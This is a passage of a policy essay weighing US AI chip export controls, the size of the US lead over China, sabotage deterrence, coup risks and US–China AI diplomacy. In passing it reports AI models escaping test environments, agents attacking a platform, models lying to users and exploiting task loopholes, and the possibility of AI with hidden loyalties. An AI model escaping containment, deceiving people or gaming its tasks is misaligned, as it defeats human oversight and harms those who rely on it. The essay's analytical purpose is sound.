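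Still, Moonshot gave up some performance in the middle of a close race, which doesn't fit a strict version of the argument. Leading US developers have had serious lapses too. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that K3 broke out of a test environment, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also done so. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The evidence supports the claims that leading Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests, that their safeguards have been easier to bypass, and that they release the weights of very capable models, but it doesn't establish that they are careless in general.

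### A head start for defenders

The length of the US lead matters most directly when developers publish model weights. A US company that builds a model able to find software flaws can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Defenders have to do this work before attackers get a comparable open-weight model, an interval that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 at four to seven months for cybersecurity.

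Most of the objections to the first argument don't apply to this benefit. The leader doesn't need to pause, and rivalry between US companies doesn't use up the interval, provided that they restrict access to their most dangerous models. More chips for Chinese developers would shorten it. The interval helps less with biology, where a new vaccine or a rule on screening DNA orders takes longer than a browser update.

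Export controls are also limited in how much time they can give defenders, because American companies publish weights too. In early December 2026 the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 82 days further behind the closed frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Holding every Chinese developer back by a year would have given defenders only those 82 days, unless Amazon and others also stopped publishing weights.

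## Could a large US lead make catastrophe more likely?

A large US lead could make catastrophe more likely by giving China a reason to attack before the lead became overwhelming, and by leaving nobody able to check whoever controlled the leading AI. If alignment is very hard, a lead gives no protection unless the leader uses it to stop AI development. A moderate lead is probably safer than a huge one or none at all, but only while AI improves gradually.

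### Deterrence by sabotage

The first worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that if only one country had it, that country might build missile defences that make nuclear retaliation useless, or cyberweapons that disable a rival's forces. A government that expected to become defenceless against a rival would have a reason to act before that happened.

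In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, later Meta's AI chief, turned this worry into a policy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

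Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China attacks US AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

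Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. One reader of the review put the steps at 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, but was mainly counting cyberattacks and other low-level sabotage. That reader gave direct strikes only about a 20% chance. Delaney also points out that the United States could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile was nuclear, so even a conventional strike on a data centre might start a nuclear war.

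Critics doubt that the threat would work. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the proposal needs a stage of AI progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt. Abecassis worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that vague thresholds can still deter. They add that most of these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. This is a fair defence of the plan, but in making it they concede that a bid for a decisive lead invites attack.

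The two sides disagree about how well data centres should be protected. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so that a worried rival has options short of war. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centres, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that if hardening makes cyberattacks and other sabotage ineffective, a rival has only missiles left. Security that protects a US company's model weights from theft could therefore also remove China's mildest means of slowing that company down.

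### How likely is an attack?

The best reason to doubt the whole argument is that nuclear deterrence might survive superintelligence. Delaney notes that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even a clever attack would probably leave dozens of warheads intact. If Chinese leaders trust their arsenal to survive, they have much less reason to gamble on a first strike. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting expert views on whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance at all.

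*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what pushes states towards preventive war. The abstract of another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from gaining one. If so, the country with the large lead may be the one to attack.

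Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also question whether preventive war is likely, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to fight a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

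The United States could try to reassure China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how it might promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, for example by writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. But the gains from breaking such a promise could far exceed any penalty, and a later government might have different aims. Patell and Guest accept that the promise would not fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would be both dominant and hostile. If China were unsure, it would need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse option. A larger US lead would reduce that uncertainty, making reassurance less effective.

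### Taiwan's chip factories

China could slow American AI without attacking American soil, by cutting off the supply of new chips from Taiwan's factories. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. World AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. A country that received no new chips for a year would end it with

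1 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 38%

of the computing power it would otherwise have had. China would lose too, because the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle and rent come from the same factories. But the United States receives more than three-quarters of new computing power, so it would lose far more.

Export controls widen this difference because each chip kept out of China reduces what Chinese firms would lose if the factories stopped. Selling chips might therefore give Beijing a small stake in keeping the factories running. But the licensed H200s, at 2% to 4% of China's stock, are too few to have much effect, and Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the AI race began.

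An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also leave existing American chips untouched, so the US would keep its roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power. If Beijing wanted to use Taiwan to stop an American breakthrough, it would have to act well beforehand, when the evidence of danger was weakest. Delaney notes that if a war over Taiwan had already begun, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

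### Can a race for dominance defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake. They start from two premises:

- Superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in ability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence.
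- Governments act mainly to survive, and they understand what superintelligence would mean.

On these premises, the racing country faces three dangers in turn. A rival may attack before the country finishes building the system. The country may then lose control of the system, because such a decisive advantage implies that AI is improving too fast for control methods to keep up. If the country keeps control, the few people in charge of the system gain overwhelming power at home.

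Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety. This is a problem for anyone who wants a lead in order to buy time, because any lead long enough to be useful would also alarm China.

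They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the last two, which would make racing pointless whatever the rival did.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

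10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

An 11% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough to justify US restraint, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, the threshold rises to 50%. Above 10, each country does best by racing whatever the other does. A large lead could therefore make a deal less likely, because it could make a government feel sure of a safe victory, and such a government will see little point in a deal.

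Katzke and Futerman object only to a crash programme to build superintelligence, which they distinguish from a general technological lead, so their argument is not against US chip policy as a whole. Beijing may not see the difference, because several American companies say they are aiming for superintelligence. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

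Inspections may also get harder. The reader who revised Delaney's probabilities noted that if the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year, a billion-dollar training run costs

$1 billion ÷ 3⁵ ≈ $4 million

after five years. A country could hide a project of that size.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The most dangerous fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the other half of the case for racing, the claim that China is racing too. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk or behave in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon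 Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies spread the story through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

These companies benefit from the story because it helps them argue against regulation. That doesn't make it false, and public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government is planning. Rendall and colleagues point to a 2025 NBC report that China had started talking about superintelligence. They also warn that China may begin to race if it comes to believe the United States already is. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore better evidence about recent Chinese aims than about how China would respond to a large American lead.

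It also weakens the argument about preventive war. If Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world, and so are not racing to build it, they have little reason to bomb data centres to stop it. They could move from indifference to alarm as AI improves, but they can't hold both attitudes at once.

### Unchecked power at home

Beating China would not determine who controls the winning system. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They consider leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials most likely to try.

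Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators today rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. AI that replaces these people removes that check, and Davidson and colleagues identify three ways it could help a coup:

- Institutions could deploy AI workers that are loyal only to the person at the top.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI that others trust, including military systems.
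- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for weapons, strategy and hacking to themselves.

The US can lead China without any one American group leading the rest. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic are level, neither has the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The danger rises if the government merges the companies or gives one of them the others' chips, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

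Defenders of a lead can reply that a close foreign race may be worse for democracy. Katzke and Futerman expect a project built in a race to be fast, secret and free of public oversight, and a secure leader could be more open. They also agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States stayed democratic. Davidson and colleagues recommend remedies that do not require a smaller lead over China: rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, access to the best systems for several groups instead of one, and government purchases of AI for critical work from several suppliers.

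A coup would also increase the danger from AI itself. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not use other people to supervise it. If the AI had its own aims, this would give it the best possible opportunity to pursue them.

### If nobody can control it

If nobody can align a superintelligence, it matters little whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes roughly this view. It argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, citing current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. It says harder problems will appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure, and it proposes halting progress toward superintelligence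 until it can be built safely.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the choice to build superintelligence depends on how hard it is to control. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk. Holding back becomes better once the chance of losing control rises above 20%, and that threshold falls if the United States is more confident that China would also hold back.

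The main reply is that a country with a large lead can stop without its rivals' agreement, while a country in a close race cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on alignment, and expected it to use the rest to establish an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China accepted American terms rather than attacking first, and if Washington cared about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

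A US lead also limits how many countries can make a catastrophic mistake. If several countries can build a dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious one. But keeping China behind doesn't stop other American companies from making the same mistake, and it helps only until China catches up.

No one yet knows how hard alignment will be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. The evidence supports neither the view that alignment is hopeless nor the view that a few months will solve it.

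### The assumptions that divide the two sides

| Question | A larger lead looks safer if | A larger lead looks more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Some extra months of work would probably be enough | It needs many years, and the leader won't stop that long |
| How fast do capabilities jump? | They rise gradually, so a lead never becomes decisive | They leap, so a rival must strike early or submit |
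| How visible is progress? | China can see that the leader has paused | China sees a bid for dominance, or can't rule one out |
| How far can people trust each government? | The leader accepts limits on its power, and China believes it will | Leaders could seize power, or China expects to be overthrown |

The speed of progress affects the other three. If AI advances very quickly, developers have less time for alignment, outsiders have less time to see what is happening, and the winner gains more from breaking its promises. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with delays while people test discoveries and build new machines. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a small lead into an enormous one. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, had argued that a decisive American lead was doubtful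 because the two countries were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a gap of a few months would not be very reassuring once AI could do the research.

Mazarr's essay dates from early 2026. By September, Dario Amodei was saying that one reason to slow down was that AI was accelerating its own development. That makes it less safe to assume progress will be gradual, though it doesn't prove there will be a sudden leap.

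### Could a moderate lead be safer?

A lead is safest if it lasts longer than the safety work the leader will actually do, but is too short for China to expect to be subjugated. Whether any lead meets both conditions depends on the pace of AI progress. If progress is gradual, China could stay a year behind and still expect to catch up, so a lead of some months would leave room for caution without provoking a war. In 2026, testers measured leads of two to eight months, which seem to fall within this range. Mazarr notes that most reports on Chinese officials' views find no fear of an approaching strategic defeat. *The IAEA Solution* also found, in a formal model, that an intermediate gap can make a deal easier to reach.

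Delaney thinks China might feel secure if it could copy or steal each American model soon after it appeared. But tighter chip controls would reduce the number of copies China could run, so being only a short time behind American models would be less reassuring.

The safe range could also disappear quickly. If automated research made progress ten times as fast in the leading country, a four-month lead would soon be worth

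4 × 10 = 40 months

of progress at the old speed. China would then face a huge gap even though neither country had gained a chip, and the leader would have only four months on the calendar to make its systems safe. The waiting period that Amodei proposes between generations of models would slow this process. It would also limit the very activity that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to provoke sabotage, provided China could verify that American companies were waiting.

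## Did loosening the controls calm or intensify US–China competition?

Licensed chip sales did little to calm the competition, mainly because Beijing didn't want most of the chips and offered no visible concession for them. There is also little sign that the sales intensified it. The truce depended more on China's exports of critical minerals and on Washington holding back new technology restrictions. AI safety talks made some progress in 2026, but neither government publicly tied the talks to chip sales.

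### Two predictions

Selling chips might show China that the United States isn't trying to cripple its economy. Chinese leaders would then have less to fear from an American lead, and agreements would be easier to make. In the race models, this reduced fear means lower enmity. If so, we should see Chinese concessions or easier talks after the controls are loosened, and setbacks in both after they are tightened.

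The opposite prediction is that Beijing would take the chips it found useful and keep building its own industry. Washington can't trade away a restriction it has already lifted, so Beijing would make concessions only when Washington threatened a new one.

### The truce of 2025

Chips were a difficult subject from the start. *London Calling*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted after trade talks in London in mid-2025 that US chip restrictions still seemed not to be open to negotiation, although Washington had scrapped some other export controls. It warned that both governments might be learning to hold on to every source of leverage they had.

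In July 2025, Washington used the H20 chip in a trade when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied its return to supplies of rare-earth magnets. Beijing evidently did not feel obliged to make concessions in return, since Chinese regulators soon discouraged firms from buying the H20 and the government announced stricter export controls on rare earths in October.

China's October controls came shortly after the US affiliates rule of 29 September, which extended BIS blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was suspending its rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing, according to Kharon. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that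 both suspensions are on the official record. Fortune (2025) reported that China also promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would in effect lift some older controls, and that Washington held off on some tariffs.

This is the clearest case of Washington trading an export control for a Chinese concession, and the control it gave up was new. That fits the second prediction. But The Wire China describes China's rare-earth curbs as forcing Washington to delay a major expansion of its controls. Both descriptions fit, because each government mostly gave up something it had introduced in the previous few weeks.

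The truce then restrained Washington in other areas. In December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US telephone networks, because officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump approved H200 sales the same month, though it is unclear whether he meant the approval as part of the bargain.

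### Chips at the 2026 summits

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an analyst quoted in The Star's *Only virtual talks, no new investment push before Xi-Trump summit* (2026) thought China was very reluctant to promise not to use rare earths as a weapon while it still wanted advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation at the last minute. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, he wanted Beijing to let in the H200s that Washington had already cleared and to ease its curbs on magnets and gallium.

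After the summit, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (Bloomberg Government's *Greer*, 2026). He called H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* dates the clearance of several Chinese buyers to just after Trump met Xi and treats it as a partial concession. But the licensing records show approvals going back to December 2025, so the summit can't explain all of them.

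China had asked for relief from the controls for years, but Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) infers that relief was no longer a priority, since the controls push Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. In its view, Beijing was trying to gain time for domestic firms and would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington didn't tighten them suddenly and sharply. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

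Chinese policy fits this reading. Early in 2026 Beijing told technology firms to pause H200 orders, and the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a supply-chain review to reduce dependence on American chips. A regulation issued in April lets more than 15 agencies retaliate in supply-chain disputes. The terms of the H200 sales also gave Chinese officials a new worry, that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States for testing and taxation, according to sources cited in TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

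Beijing still cared about other controls. In the days before the May summit, its Commerce Ministry attacked the MATCH Act, a US bill to restrict chipmaking equipment, and in the 2025 trade talks it had asked for high-bandwidth memory. Equipment and memory would help China make its own chips, whereas H200s would compete with those chips. The US therefore had little leverage over Beijing from offering or refusing H200 licences.

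At the Washington summit in September, Greer said the trade talks did not cover chips that need a licence, which he called the "crown jewels of American technology" (The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026)). The two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027, but tension over minerals continued. Greer told the Senate in July that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth's *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (2026)). In September the White House was still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

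### The AI talks

CSIS notes that after the May summit China announced a dialogue on AI, with no date, and the United States at first issued no matching statement. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI risks in 2024, while Washington was still tightening its chip controls, so talks evidently didn't depend on loosening them. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*, noted that the two leaders' discussion of AI guardrails in May had produced no signed agreement.

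In September, US and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the summit that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council published nearly identical texts, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

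The incident channel was still mostly an intention in mid-November. Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or how the government receiving an alert should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

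The AI dialogue and the trade talks shared a forum, so the two governments could easily have bargained over chips and safety together. Greer's description of the talks suggests that the US deliberately kept licensed chips out of them.

### A tightening three days before a summit

On 16 November 2026 BIS released its rule restricting Chinese firms' access to chips in overseas data centres. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures". Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, thought the rule might also upset an unwritten bargain that supported the truce, under which Washington imposes no new technology curbs and China keeps critical minerals flowing.

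The Shenzhen summit went ahead warmly three days after this tightening, which should have damaged it if loosening builds trust. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation using AI should start without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

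| Date | US decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Resumed H20 licensing | China discouraged purchases and, in October, tightened rare-earth controls |
| September 2025 | Extended blacklists to affiliates | China tightened rare-earth controls, then both governments suspended their new measures |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales | China told firms to pause orders; after the May summit it announced an AI dialogue |
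| November 2026 | Restricted remote access | China promised countermeasures; the leaders met and agreed on human involvement in military AI |

Four cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the leaders were also considering tariffs, Taiwan and the war in Iran. Officials may have prepared the military agreement long before the November rule, and a promise to keep humans involved is easy to make while nobody can check it. China could also respond to the rule later. Its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to end on 27 November, so China could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse, and the wider truce had only weeks left.

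Still, the cases count against the first prediction in its simple form. Neither loosening led to a clear Chinese concession, and the most concrete statement on military AI followed a tightening. The second prediction is right that Beijing pursued self-reliance regardless, but it overstates how much leverage Washington gave away. Bessent attributed the low H200 sales to "a paucity of orders" as China built its own chips. Remote access may have been better leverage because Chinese developers depended on it, but Washington restricted it without publicly asking for anything in exchange.

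### Congress moves to restrict the president

The sales had a clearer effect on American politics. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, a chip-control measure, from the annual defence bill. A year later the company had much less support. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls during Xi's September visit. After Huang's resignation, many Republicans also signalled support for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls Is So Important*. Scissors and Wong (2026), of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't credibly claim it wants to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China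 can exploit.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill. This was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

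| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; targets remote access; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives partner countries 150 days to align their own controls |

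BIS already presumed denial for Blackwell chips, so the AI Overwatch Act would mostly change who decides whether China can buy them. In August 2025 Trump had suggested selling China a weakened Blackwell for a share of the revenue. If the bill became law in December 2026, no president could make such an offer before mid-2028, whether for money, minerals or an AI agreement. This would stop presidents from trading the controls away, but also remove a concession Washington might want to use in a serious negotiation.

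The Chip Security Act could take a while to have any effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and let it choose among several kinds. One option was "periodic" inspections, which Rehman thinks would give companies time to remove incriminating evidence first. Nvidia acted first on one point, announcing on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

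The MATCH Act is the most likely of the three to provoke Beijing, because it affects China's ability to make its own chips. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so. When the three measures first entered the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

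### Would China slow down?

Americans who oppose slowing AI development often argue that China would keep going and overtake the United States. Bessent argued similarly when he announced the agreement on military AI, saying a US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Supporters of a slowdown, including Dario Amodei, cite the same rivalry to argue for chip controls that would lengthen the American lead.

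Both camps need to know how Chinese leaders see the danger of AI. In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Straits Times, 2026).

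The essay makes it harder to claim that Beijing is indifferent to losing control of AI. It doesn't show that Beijing would pause, because it doesn't call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general approach "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* suggests that these companies take human-level AI seriously but don't yet expect superintelligence. If so, they may see little reason to stop, even if Party theorists are worried.

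Chip sales probably didn't prompt the essay, which appeared when few licensed H200s had reached China and Washington was tightening its rules again. American negotiators could discuss the risk of losing control, which the essay raises, even if China doesn't want American chips. If both governments used a channel for communicating about incidents, that would be better evidence of China's intentions than the essay, and they could start one without agreeing to slow down.
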